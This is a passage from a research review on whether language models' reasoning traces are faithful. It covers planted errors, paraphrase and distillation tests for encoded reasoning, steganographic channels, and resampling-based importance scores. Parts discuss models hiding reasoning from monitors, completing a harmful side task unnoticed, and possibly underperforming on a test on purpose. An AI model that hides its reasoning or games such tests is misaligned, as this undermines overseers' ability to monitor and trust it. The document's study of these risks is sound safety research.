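The DeepSeek model followed far fewer errors, which Jia and Mu attribute to self-checking learned in training. But for this model they planted the errors in the written solution, after the thinking section. The model may already have worked out the answer by then and so depended less on the altered step.

Jia and Mu also used classifiers to predict from Gemma's internal values whether it would ignore an error. The classifiers were 79.4% accurate, about 12 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Jia and Mu then tried to control the behaviour by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern of values, or direction, to the model's internal values while it writes. Over 11,556 generations, the direction linked to following errors had no more effect than random directions. Combining eight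 directions at the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where Gemma had followed the error, but had little effect where Gemma had ignored it. The classifiers apparently found values that accompany the behaviour but don't control it, at least not in a way that simple addition can exploit.

### Scoring steps as "true" or "decorative"

A step can matter even if an error planted in it doesn't change the final answer. Suppose a model works out an answer and then checks it by a second method. If only the check is altered, the model can still get the answer from the first calculation, so the test would count the check as unused. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore test every step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in those too.

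They add a small number between −3 and 3 to each number in a step, or delete the step if it contains none. Then they append the words "The final result is" and record the probability of y*, the answer that the model gives after its complete trace. Let C be the earlier steps and s the step under test, with C′ and s′ as their altered versions:

- necessity: N = p(y* | C, s) − p(y* | C, s′)
- sufficiency: F = p(y* | C′, s) − p(y* | C′, s′)
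- True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|N| + |F|)

Two invented examples show how different steps can get the same score. With a calculation on which everything depends, the probability of y* might be 0.9 when the calculation is intact and 0.2 when it is altered, but 0.1 either way if the earlier steps are wrong. Then N = 0.7, F = 0 and the score is 0.35. With a redundant check, the probability might be 0.9 either way if the earlier steps are intact, but if they contain errors, 0.8 when the check is intact and 0.1 when it is altered. Then N = 0, F = 0.7 and the score is also 0.35. A test that measured only N would not detect the check's effect.

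Zhao and colleagues first applied this to three small reasoning models solving competition mathematics problems. A later revision of the paper adds models of up to a trillion parameters. For the distilled Qwen model on AIME, a difficult American contest, the average score was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps decorative. High-scoring steps were scattered among them but were more common later in the trace.

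Some self-checks also scored close to zero. These are passages such as "Wait, let me recompute", which many people read as signs of real reflection. About 12% of the Qwen model's self-checks scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those by Nemotron, a model from Nvidia. In one example, the model calculates that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes that it will compute this more accurately, and gets 4.14 again. When the researchers altered the numbers before such low-scoring checks, they could always make the model's answer wrong, even if the check held enough information to recover the right one.

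The self-check result is strong evidence, though a model that meets several wrong statements and one right one may just follow the majority. The overall percentages are weaker evidence. A step that is completely necessary but not sufficient has N = 1 and F = 0, so it scores 0.5. A step has to matter in both situations to pass 0.7, so the 2.3% is not the share of steps that matter.

A bigger problem is that, as in early answering, a forced answer may not show the effect of an early step that later steps have not yet used. This might explain why later steps scored higher, and it means that steps labeled "decorative" can include ones the model needs.

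It may also explain an apparent conflict with Jia and Mu. Zhao and colleagues found about as many low-scoring steps on AIME as on easier mathematics, and concluded that harder problems do not necessarily make reasoning more faithful. But a model can depend heavily on a trace even if most single steps in it have little effect. Long solutions to hard problems contain dead ends and repetition, as well as early steps that score too low when the model is forced to answer.

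Unlike Jia and Mu, Zhao and colleagues managed to steer their models. They took the average difference in internal values between the highest- and lowest-scoring steps and added it to a step containing an error that the model had been ignoring. At the best layer, this made Qwen give a wrong answer in 55% of cases on one contest dataset, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size. Subtracting the difference from errors that had misled the model restored the right answer in 55.7% of cases, but a random direction did so in 26.9%, so this effect is less impressive. Llama was harder to steer, giving a wrong answer in 17.6% of cases in the first test. The contrast with Gemma may come from how the reasoning ends, since a model forced to answer has no chance to recover from the steering.

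### Which errors do the most damage

There are ways to spoil a solution besides inserting a wrong number. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered partly finished solutions to GSM8K problems and had 13 models complete them, using 100 problems for each kind of alteration. The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points.

| Alteration | Example | Average change | Largest drop |
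|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 9 × 4 = 15 | −18.0 | −58 |
| Changed unit | 14,400 seconds in place of 240 minutes | −8.6 | −33 |
| False opinion | "The problem author thinks 40+5=4", after the correct sum | −2.8 | −17 |
| Missing steps | jumping to "Therefore, the answer is" | −2.2 | −15 |
| Irrelevant additions | a character's birth year | −0.4 | −6 |

Wrong results did by far the most damage, mostly to small models. Ministral 3B lost 58 points and Gemma 3 4B lost 56, while GPT-5.2 lost 7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. Model size mattered much less for the other alterations. The sizes of the closed models are guesses, but the contrast between the smallest models and the rest doesn't depend on them.

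The changed units may not be errors. The altered values are correct, and many questions ask how long something takes without naming a unit, so an answer in seconds may be right but still be marked wrong.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96% to 61% in this study, but Jia and Mu found that the model followed only 12.4% of the altered numbers. One likely reason is that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal always changed the result of a calculation, which the next step usually needs, while Jia and Mu could change any number or operator in a step, including ones that nothing later uses. One study also edited ready-made solutions, while the other edited the model's own trace. The rate at which a model follows errors is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the edit.

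### Reversed directions for a driving model

The largest drop came from a model that hardly needed its trace. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that look at a camera image, write some reasoning and then choose a driving action. One task was navigating underground car parks, for instance by following signs to the exit. The researchers kept the image but replaced the trace with a fixed one that did not match the scene. The navigation F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100% and penalises both missed and mistaken decisions, fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. A version of the model trained and tested without traces scored 73.5%.

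To check whether the model was just copying words from its context, Lin and colleagues ran a control in which they randomly reversed the direction words in the model's own description of each scene. The score fell to 16.8%. They infer that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning rather than surface patterns in its wording.

This control does not rule out copying. The traces in this task end with a line stating the decision, such as a right turn, and the answer then repeats the direction. If someone changes "right" to "left" throughout the trace, a model that only copies the last direction word will turn left, and so will one that follows the argument. A better test would reverse the evidence and delete the stated decision, or keep the decision and reverse only the evidence. If the model then turned in the direction the evidence supported, it would have to be using more than the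 last direction word.

The path-plotting task points the same way. There, reversing the directions raised the average error only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres. Lin and colleagues also blanked out the trace with meaningless tokens of equal length. With d for the correct decision, v for the image, q for the instructions, r for the trace and r̃ for the blanked version, they calculate:

contribution of the trace = log p(d | v, q, r) − log p(d | v, q, r̃)

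The average was 1.81 for navigation and 0.09 for paths. If these are natural logarithms, the probability of the correct decision fell to about a sixth of its original value for navigation and by less than a tenth for paths. The trace includes a direction that the model can copy into its navigation answer, but no coordinates for the path.

### From the draft to the answer

Reasoning models often write in two stages, first a long thinking draft and then a short explanation with the final answer. An error in the draft's conclusion can disappear in the second stage. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) introduced two measures for the step from draft to answer, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) restates them as formulas. Let x be the question, T′ a draft with an altered conclusion, G the explanation that the model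 writes before its answer, and M the model's answer. The symbol ∅ means that the model must answer without writing an explanation first.

- draft reliance = 1 if M(x, T′, G) = M(x, T′, ∅), otherwise 0
- draft-answer consistency = 1 if the final answer equals the conclusion stated in T′, otherwise 0

Xiong and colleagues read a reliance of 1 as a sign that the draft fully determines the answer. It can't show that alone. A model that ignores the draft and answers from the question both times will also score 1. The two measures are much more informative together:

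| Reliance | Consistency | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the model accepts the altered conclusion with or without an explanation |
| 1 | 0 | the model disregards the altered conclusion, or corrects it without needing to write |
| 0 | 0 | the immediate answer often follows the draft, and the explanation then overturns it |
| 0 | 1 | the model arrives at the draft's conclusion only after writing an explanation |

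Xiong and colleagues applied these measures to versions of two models saved at different points in training. They compared the results with those from a test of whether traces reveal the influence of hints in the question. For Qwen3-4B, versions that did well on one test tended to do well on the other. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the link was less regular on general questions. A larger model had written the original drafts for three of the five datasets. High consistency on those datasets therefore partly measures how readily a model adopts the larger model's conclusion.

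### Ignoring, repairing and obeying

When the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have used the step, found the error and corrected it. Correction would be evidence that the model reads its own reasoning closely, but Lanham and colleagues count both cases as signs of post-hoc reasoning.

Reading the continuation helps show how a model handled a planted error when the model says what it is doing. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report that Gemini 3 Flash, given a solution stating that 40 − 7 is 89, called the figure a typo and recalculated. Mistral Large proposed to review the solution for mistakes and then wrote the correct value without mentioning the wrong one. Some models give no sign that they noticed the error, so a reader cannot tell whether they silently corrected it or ignored it.

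To measure how unstable the distinction is, Jia and Mu had a language model sort the same 15,336 continuations under four differently worded instructions, leaving out those that had followed the error. The share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording. The two human labellers mostly agreed with each other but matched the published three-way labels on only 76% of the sample, usually because they saw no explicit correction where the language model had reported one. Estimates of how often models follow an error are therefore much more trustworthy than estimates of how often they repair one.

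Using both endings distinguishes some of these cases. If the forced answer is wrong but the continuation ends correctly, the error had an effect and the model corrected it while writing. If the forced answer is already right, the model either never used the step or corrected it internally, and we can't tell which from the text. Zhao and colleagues also put errors in the earlier steps, which removes one source of the correct value. If leaving a step intact then restores the right answer, the model must have used that step. However, a capable model can still recalculate from the original numbers in the question.

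A changed answer is ambiguous too, because it may not follow from the planted error. In one problem in *Fragile Thoughts*, the correct partial solution says that 42 + 14 = 56 buttons, half of which someone takes away. When the 56 was changed to 54, GPT-4o mini answered 27, which is half of 54. In another problem, the inserted text said that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. This led Ministral 8B to reinterpret the whole question and answer 60 instead of the correct 45, without using the 4. A test that only counts changed answers would treat both cases alike. Checking for the specific wrong answer that the error implies would distinguish them, as would planting several different numbers to see whether the answers change accordingly.

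Even when an answer follows the planted error, the model may only be following whatever text is in its context. The driving model did about as well without a trace as with one, but it followed a false trace that contradicted its own camera. Its decisions therefore causally depended on the trace, which matters for security because, as Jia and Mu point out, wrong steps can enter a model's context through web pages, tools or other models. The result is much weaker evidence of how the model reaches decisions when nobody interferes. Planted errors are usually off-policy, and a model may treat them as instructions or as part of the problem. A test of how the model normally relies on its reasoning needs to compare planted errors with sentences the model would have produced itself.

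## Rewording the reasoning to look for hidden information

Unlike planting an error, paraphrasing a trace should change its wording but keep its meaning. Researchers paraphrase traces because the choice of words, punctuation or layout might carry information that the model uses later but a human reader would not notice. They call this encoded reasoning. If it happens, someone checking a trace for signs of misbehaviour could read every line and still miss part of the reasoning.

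If the wording carries useful information, a paraphrase should destroy it and accuracy should fall. With C for the original trace and f(C) for its paraphrase:

effect of the wording = accuracy with C − accuracy with f(C)

A result near zero suggests that the model uses only the meaning of the reasoning, provided that the paraphrase preserves that meaning and removes everything else. Both conditions are hard to guarantee.

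### Rewording the start of a trace

Lanham and colleagues had two reasons to think that training might produce encoded reasoning. Rewarding correct answers while discouraging long ones could push a model to pack more information into each word. Training also rewards answers that people approve of, so a model might learn to disguise reasoning that would lose their approval.

In the 2023 experiment, a language model reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the tested model wrote the rest of the reasoning and then answered. The paraphraser was not given the question, so it was unlikely to steer the text towards the right answer. The researchers did not reword the whole trace, because a good paraphrase would keep the answer stated near the end, and the tested model could copy it.

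Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all of the eight tasks, however much of the trace Lanham and colleagues reworded. They concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to explain why traces improve accuracy.

On most of these tasks, though, reasoning improved accuracy only slightly, so paraphrasing it could remove little of that gain. The exception was the algebra problems in AQuA. Another weakness is that the tested model finishes the trace in its own words, so it could start encoding information again as soon as the paraphrase ends. The result is reasonable evidence about a 2023 model that wrote four sentences at a time, but it is little evidence about models trained to reason at length.

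### Training a model on reworded traces

In 2025 Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for hidden information in the reasoning of an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most direct method would be to reword each paragraph as soon as the model has written it, so that the model continues from the paraphrase instead of its own wording. Roger tried this briefly and gave it up. Just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by 7%. Text in an unfamiliar style might distract the model even more, so a further drop in accuracy would not have shown that the original wording contained hidden information. A drop in accuracy after truncating the reasoning can mislead in the same way.

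Roger instead used distillation, which means training one model to imitate text from another:

1. Collect 10,000 traces in which the early Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a mathematics problem correctly.
2. Have an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them. Discard the roughly 10% of cases where the paraphrase is more than 25% longer or shorter than the original.
3. Take the base model, which has not yet gone through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). Train one copy on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.
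4. Let both copies solve MATH problems, writing their own reasoning from start to finish, and compare their accuracy.

The copy trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original traces and the copy trained on paraphrases were almost equally accurate. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had acquired an encoding during reinforcement learning, only the first copy could have learned it, so the second should have done worse.

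Roger later estimated how much encoding such a small gap could hide. If the paraphrase removed at least a fifth of whatever the wording carried, the full contribution of the wording would be at most five times the gap:

contribution of the wording ≤ gap ÷ share removed ≈ 1.4 ÷ 0.2 = 7 percentage points

Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so the wording could account for only a small part of the benefit. The 1.4-point gap could also be chance, given about 1,500 sampled answers. But the calculation assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the information lost, and Roger pointed out that a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points. A five-point gap in a future model would be much more worrying, because by the same calculation encoding could then explain half the benefit.

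Roger's other experiments suggest that this kind of training is sensitive to damage in the text. This needed checking because *Beyond Semantics* had found that models trained on irrelevant traces can do about as well as models trained on correct ones. With a weaker base model, deleting 5% of the words from the training traces lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. The loss was about the same for original and reworded traces. Training on empty traces or on filler also gave poor results, so the content of the traces mattered.

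The paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning too. In one published example, the original trace contains the correct result that csc 330° is −2, followed by a suggestion to double-check it. The paraphrase contains a false statement that the result is wrong. The model trained on such text still did about as well as the other model, so these errors seem to have done little harm on MATH. On a task where they mattered more, they could have lowered accuracy, and the drop could have looked like evidence of encoded information.

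Even a perfect paraphrase would show only that a model can reach the same accuracy without an encoding, not that the original model didn't use one. Roger also notes that an encoding could help a model discover good methods during reinforcement learning, and that the distilled copy would then inherit those methods in plain language.

### The test on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has since added the method to its pre-release model checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, says that the model's reasoning consistently looked like ordinary language. To check for anything less visible, the company repeated Roger's procedure with 11,000 mathematics traces. Claude Sonnet 4 reworded them under new instructions, because the earlier paraphraser had often copied long passages unchanged. The two trained copies then attempted the problems from the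 2025 AIME contest, 16 times each.

Their performance was "very similar". Anthropic concludes that most of the information the model uses from its traces on mathematics tasks is probably understandable to people. The test is expensive, so the company ran it on a version from before training ended. But it expects that any encoding would have emerged gradually and that most of the reinforcement learning was already complete.

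"Most" is the right word because the test could easily miss a small effect. The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems and each copy gave 480 answers, so a difference of two or three percentage points could be chance.

The choice of problems has also drawn criticism. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, asks why a model would hide its reasoning on contest mathematics, where it has nothing to hide. The only motive there would be efficiency. Roger meant to test that possibility, since some people expected models to abandon ordinary English just because it is wordy. The results count against this, at least for models allowed to write at length, but they provide much less evidence about a model that encodes its reasoning only to conceal something.

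Another test in the same system card required the model to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggests that the newer model either refers to the task less conspicuously or leaves it out. Rewording these traces and checking whether the model still completes the side task might help distinguish these explanations, though paraphrasing can't reveal reasoning that is missing from the text.

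Anthropic has kept checking later models for encoded reasoning, and its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview again has a section on ruling it out. As of that month, no other leading developer had publicly reported such a test, according to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

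### What a paraphrase leaves in and takes out

Anwar and colleagues also raise the main objection to the method, that nobody had checked whether paraphrasing removes hidden information. They tested this by hiding information themselves.

They trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to summarise loan applications and, separately, to accept or reject applicants based on the summaries. In the training data, the correct decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality. The summaries conveyed the nationality through one of six hidden channels. Two used the layout, two used the wording or sentence structure, and two used the meaning, through what the summary said about the applicant. The model read all six perfectly before any rewording.

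The researchers then reworded 1,000 summaries for each channel with both a mild and a strong paraphraser. The mild one used instructions adapted from Roger's. The strong one was instructed to disrupt any hidden signal while keeping the meaning. The table shows how often the model still made the decision indicated by the hidden information. Guessing would give 50%.

| Where the information was | After mild rewording | After strong rewording |
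|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording or sentence structure | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The mild paraphraser left five of the six channels readable, although all six were simple. Roger's calculation assumed that at least a fifth of the hidden information would disappear. Only two channels lost that much, as measured by how far accuracy dropped towards 50%. The mild paraphraser mostly rearranged existing phrases, and 46% to 74% of the two-word sequences in its output also appeared in the original.

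The two channels that used the meaning survived both paraphrasers almost intact. A paraphrase that preserves meaning also preserves whatever the meaning conveys, so better rewording cannot remove these channels.

The strong paraphraser was more effective against information hidden in layout and wording, but it sometimes damaged the content. A language model compared 100 pairs of original and reworded summaries for each channel. It judged that relevant content was damaged in 12% to 24% of pairs, depending on the channel, and in 16% overall, compared with about 3% for the mild paraphraser. Some of the errors were serious. One rewording changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, and another changed 12 years of employment to "a decade and a half".

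Anwar and colleagues then tried both paraphrasers on 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden information, so any change had to come from damage to the content. The strong paraphraser lowered overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but accuracy on applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%, while accuracy on the others rose from 71% to 74%. The paraphraser had often replaced exact figures for high expenses with vague phrases, which made weak applicants look better than they were.

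These failures weaken the evidence from either result of the distillation test. If the two copies perform equally well, the original model may have used no encoding, or the paraphraser may have left the encoding in place for both copies to learn. The original traces may also have contained an encoding that neither copy could learn from roughly 10,000 examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, paraphrasing may have removed an encoding, but it may also have damaged the reasoning or produced a style that is harder to imitate.

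An invented example shows how much the test's miss rate can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model uses an encoding, and that a model without one passes the test 95% of the time. If the test misses one encoding in ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If it misses five in six, a pass lowers it only to about 9%.

The loan experiment does not establish the miss rate for Claude, because its encodings were planted, its texts were not mathematics, and a small model did the rewording. Anthropic's newer paraphraser is more capable and copies less. Anthropic could measure the miss rate by planting known encodings in some of its mathematics traces before rewording them. Without such a check, it is hard to say how reassuring a pass should be.

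Anwar and colleagues propose a different test that requires no paraphrasing. They compare how much a trace helps the model that wrote it with how much it helps another model of similar ability. For each reader:

usable information = accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it

The "steganographic gap" is the usable information the writer gets from a trace minus what the other model gets. If a trace raises the writer's accuracy from 40% to 90% and the other model's from 40% to 60%, the gap is 50 − 20 = 30 points, so three fifths of the information the writer can use is unavailable to the other model.

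The researchers also used this measure to confirm that training pressure can produce altered wording that still matters to the answer. However, the measure needs a task with known answers, and the gap will be close to zero if the hidden information concerns something else. A gap can also appear because the second model is less capable, so the researchers recommend comparing several readers. Finally, a model that knew about the test could deliberately do badly on it.

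### How hard encoded reasoning is to learn

When a test misses many encodings, the conclusion depends heavily on how likely encoding was before the test. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (September 2026), Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel provided evidence on that likelihood by directly trying to teach models to encode information.

One study compared three skills: hiding a given message in ordinary text, working through a problem in openly illegible text, and working through a problem in text that looks like a normal answer to another question. A human reader would notice illegible text at once but would overlook hidden messages and concealed reasoning. Concealed reasoning, the third skill, is the main threat to anyone who relies on traces, because it hides the computation itself.

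Each problem required tracking something through a series of changes, such as a ball under one of five moving cups. The models wrote the text as their visible output, with their usual reasoning switched off, and a separate model rated how suspicious it looked. Schulz and colleagues also measured no-trace accuracy, because a model might track the ball internally and write down the positions afterwards. Concealed text has to raise accuracy above that level to show that the model used it.

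Given only instructions and examples, none of eight leading models used concealed reasoning to beat its no-trace accuracy on the cup problem. They usually encoded the first few positions correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models had worked out those first positions internally and merely copied them into the text.

Training helped with some of the three skills more than others. With reinforcement learning, a 35-billion-parameter model learned illegible reasoning almost immediately and hidden messages in about a hundred steps. On concealed reasoning, it got only 69% of the values right after 760 steps, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers also trained six models on worked examples. When these models learned concealed reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as for hidden messages, and several combinations of model and task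 never succeeded.

The one exception was an artificial task that made concealment unusually easy, where models learned concealed reasoning under all three kinds of teaching. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 learned it from instructions and examples alone, answering 92% of problems correctly, compared with 46% without a reasoning trace. So concealed reasoning is hard to learn in general, but possible.

Schulz and colleagues also re-examined an earlier result that had seemed to show encoded reasoning. Artur Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) had reported that GPT-4.5 tracked directions slightly better when asked to hide its reasoning in its text (75.6% correct versus 72.1%). GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues used seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the task a second time, which could help by itself, so they added the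 same explanation to the comparison prompt.

After this correction, one of the two hiding methods gave no clear advantage in any of the seven models, while the other still helped two of them. In a larger run with about 4,000 answers per model, the advantage was 3.7 points for GPT-5-nano and 5.3 points for Qwen3-235B.

If hidden reasoning had caused this advantage, the text should have contained the correct intermediate directions. Decoding the text from all seven models recovered only 10% to 40% of these directions, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models had rarely followed the hiding instructions.

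Answers with more accurate hidden text were also no more likely to be correct. The slope relating the two was 0.05 for Qwen3-235B (95% interval −0.30 to 0.41) and −0.18 for GPT-5-nano (−0.61 to 0.24), where zero means no link. These intervals are wide enough that a moderate link remains possible. The failed decoding is stronger evidence, because a model can hardly have relied on directions it did not write down.

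Extra room to compute did not explain the advantage either. On the longest problems, Qwen3-235B scored 58.3% with the hiding instructions. When it wrote an ordinary answer first, with no request to hide anything, it scored 48.6%, about the same as the 49.9% in the corrected comparison. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the instructions made the model work through the problem one move at a time as it wrote, but they have not tested this.

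These findings make Anthropic's results easier to believe. If models struggle to conceal reasoning even when trained to, they seem less likely to learn it by accident. The evidence is weaker for the most capable models, because Schulz and colleagues could test those only with prompts and trained mainly smaller ones. Size made a clear difference on the task where concealment was easy. When training rewarded only the final answer, the 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance, while a 397-billion-parameter model reached 100% within 30 steps.

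## Regenerating the reasoning from each sentence

Planted errors and paraphrases are often off-policy. Resampling avoids this problem because the model writes its own replacement for a sentence and for everything after it. Bogdan and colleagues compare the resulting answers with those the model gives when the sentence stays in place. They score each sentence by the difference and call this score counterfactual importance.

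### The procedure

To score a sentence Sᵢ:

1. Keep the trace up to the sentence before Sᵢ and have the model write the rest 100 times. Each rollout opens with its own replacement sentence, Tᵢ.
2. Keep the trace up to and including Sᵢ, and again have the model write the rest 100 times.
3. Drop the rollouts from step 1 in which Tᵢ means nearly the same as Sᵢ.
4. Count the final answers in both sets and calculate the KL divergence between them.

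Let A′ be the answer in the rollouts without the sentence and A the answer in those with it, and let ≉ stand for "differs in meaning from". The score is:

importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

Bogdan and colleagues compare the meanings of sentences with a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (|u| × |v|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below 0.8. The researchers chose 0.8 because it was the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different.

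The filter can change a score greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the rollouts that keep a sentence end correctly. When the experimenter removes the sentence, 60 of the 100 new rollouts open with the same idea in other words, and 80% of those end correctly. The other 40 open with a different idea, and only 20% of those end correctly. Using all 100 rollouts, of which 56% are correct, gives a score of 0.15 nats. Using only the 40 that open differently gives 0.83 nats. Without the filter, a sentence could seem unimportant just because the model usually restates it after it is removed.

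Bogdan and colleagues mainly used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger version of the distilled Qwen model that Jia and Mu tested. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace that ended correctly and one that did not. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens. The researchers left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

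### Planning or calculation

The researchers also measured "forced-answer importance" on the same traces. They used early answering, sampling 100 answers after each sentence. A sentence's score is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers sampled just before and just after it.

A language model sorted the sentences by function. About 33% were calculations, 20% recalled facts or formulas, 16% stated a plan, and 14% expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step. Calculations scored highest when measured with forced answers. With resampling, planning and doubt or backtracking scored highest, while calculations and recalled facts scored lower. The resampling result was similar for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems.

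Bogdan and colleagues consider resampling the more informative measure, but both results can be right because the two methods measure different things. A forced answer depends on what the model can work out from the text so far, so a calculation can change it by adding a new result. Resampling measures where the reasoning is likely to end up. Once the model has chosen a method, it will usually do the calculations it requires, so if one is deleted, the model does it again and little changes. A plan contains no result, so it may not affect a forced answer at all, but a different plan can lead to a different answer a hundred sentences later.

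The model may still need a sentence that gets a low score from resampling. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long multiplication that the model can do reliably but still has to do. Deleted content can also return later in the trace, so Macar and colleagues count how many resamples it takes to eliminate it. They call this count the sentence's resilience.

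### How many bits does 66666 have?

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits correspond to 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero isn't counted.

The model starts with the shortcut, getting 20 in sentence 8 and repeating that answer in sentence 11. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 12, the model mentions the actual problem, that a leading zero might affect the count. But the share of correct rollouts rises sharply only with sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". No other sentence in the trace has a higher counterfactual importance.

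In the sentences that follow, the model mostly carries out this plan. By sentence 33 it has converted the number to 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so in sentence 41 the model concludes that the number has 19 bits. It then notices that this contradicts its earlier answer, redoes the conversion, and gets 419,430 again. In sentence 66 it suggests that leading zeros do not count, but it still goes back and forth for several sentences. The rollouts do not all end with 19 until after sentence 73.

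Forced answers do not detect the turning point at sentence 13 because that sentence only proposes a method. If the model has to answer immediately afterwards, the best answer available is still the 20 it has already written.

The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two of them led to the right answer. In one of those two, the model proposes converting to decimal first, which is nearly the same as the original, and the filter is meant to remove such close matches. In another replacement, the model notes that 6 is 0110 in binary. That rollout ended with a wrong answer, even though the sentence looks to a reader like the most direct route to the solution. A single rollout is weak evidence, but it illustrates why reading a trace may be a poor way to find its decisive sentences.

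### How one sentence leads to another

The same rollouts can also show how a sentence affects later sentences. For a later sentence Sⱼ:

importance(Sᵢ → Sⱼ) = P(Sⱼ appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(Sⱼ appears | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ)

Sⱼ "appears" in a rollout if any sentence in that rollout has a similarity of at least 0.8 to Sⱼ. The value is positive if Sᵢ makes the later sentence Sⱼ more likely to appear, and negative if Sᵢ makes it less likely.

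Bogdan and colleagues illustrate this with an incorrect trace. The problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model counts 187 fours and 98 eights and gets a difference of 89. The correct answer is 90, and the model is off by one because it counts only 48 fours in the units place when there are 49.

Stating the difference of 89 makes the model 24 percentage points more likely to write that this seems large. That doubt makes each of five later checks 25 to 32 points more likely. One of these checks re-examines the hundreds place, where the count was already right, and makes the final wrong answer 41 points more likely. The doubt affected what the model wrote, but the checking did not correct the mistake, so a reader who took the checks as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

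These values include indirect effects. If a plan makes a calculation more likely, and the calculation makes a check more likely, the plan's value includes its effect on the check. To look for direct links, the researchers interfered with the model's attention between sentences.

### How the chance of success changes along a trace

Bachmann and colleagues, who work at Apple, followed a simpler quantity. The "potential" of a partial trace is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from there:

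potential(c₁ … cₜ) = P(correct answer | question, c₁ … cₜ)

The estimate of the potential at each point used 128 rollouts. Unlike KL divergence, the potential shows whether a passage helped or hurt, but it doesn't measure shifts from one wrong answer to another.

The main experiment used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The researchers collected 128 traces per problem, kept those that ended correctly, and left out problems that a model always solved. They then divided each trace into 20 parts and looked for four patterns:

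- an "insight", where the potential rises by at least 40 points from one part to the next, not counting the last two steps
- a "late spike", where it is still below 5% just before the end
- a "tangent", where it falls by at least 30 points, at once or gradually
- a "monotone" curve, which never falls by more than 10 points in one step

| Model | Insight | Late spike | Tangent | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
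| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 14% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 6% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 55% | 10% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 0% | 18% | 36% |

Some of the rises in potential make sense to a reader, but the steps that are hard for a model are apparently not always the ones that look hard. In one problem about the dimensions of a box, the potential fell sharply when Qwen2.5-7B tried an inequality that did not lead to the solution, and recovered when the model stated that two of the dimensions were equal. But the last rise in that trace came from simple arithmetic, even though the model had just done harder arithmetic reliably. In another problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B set up a system of equations and solved it for one variable with little gain in potential. Most of the gain came from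 substituting that value to find the second variable.

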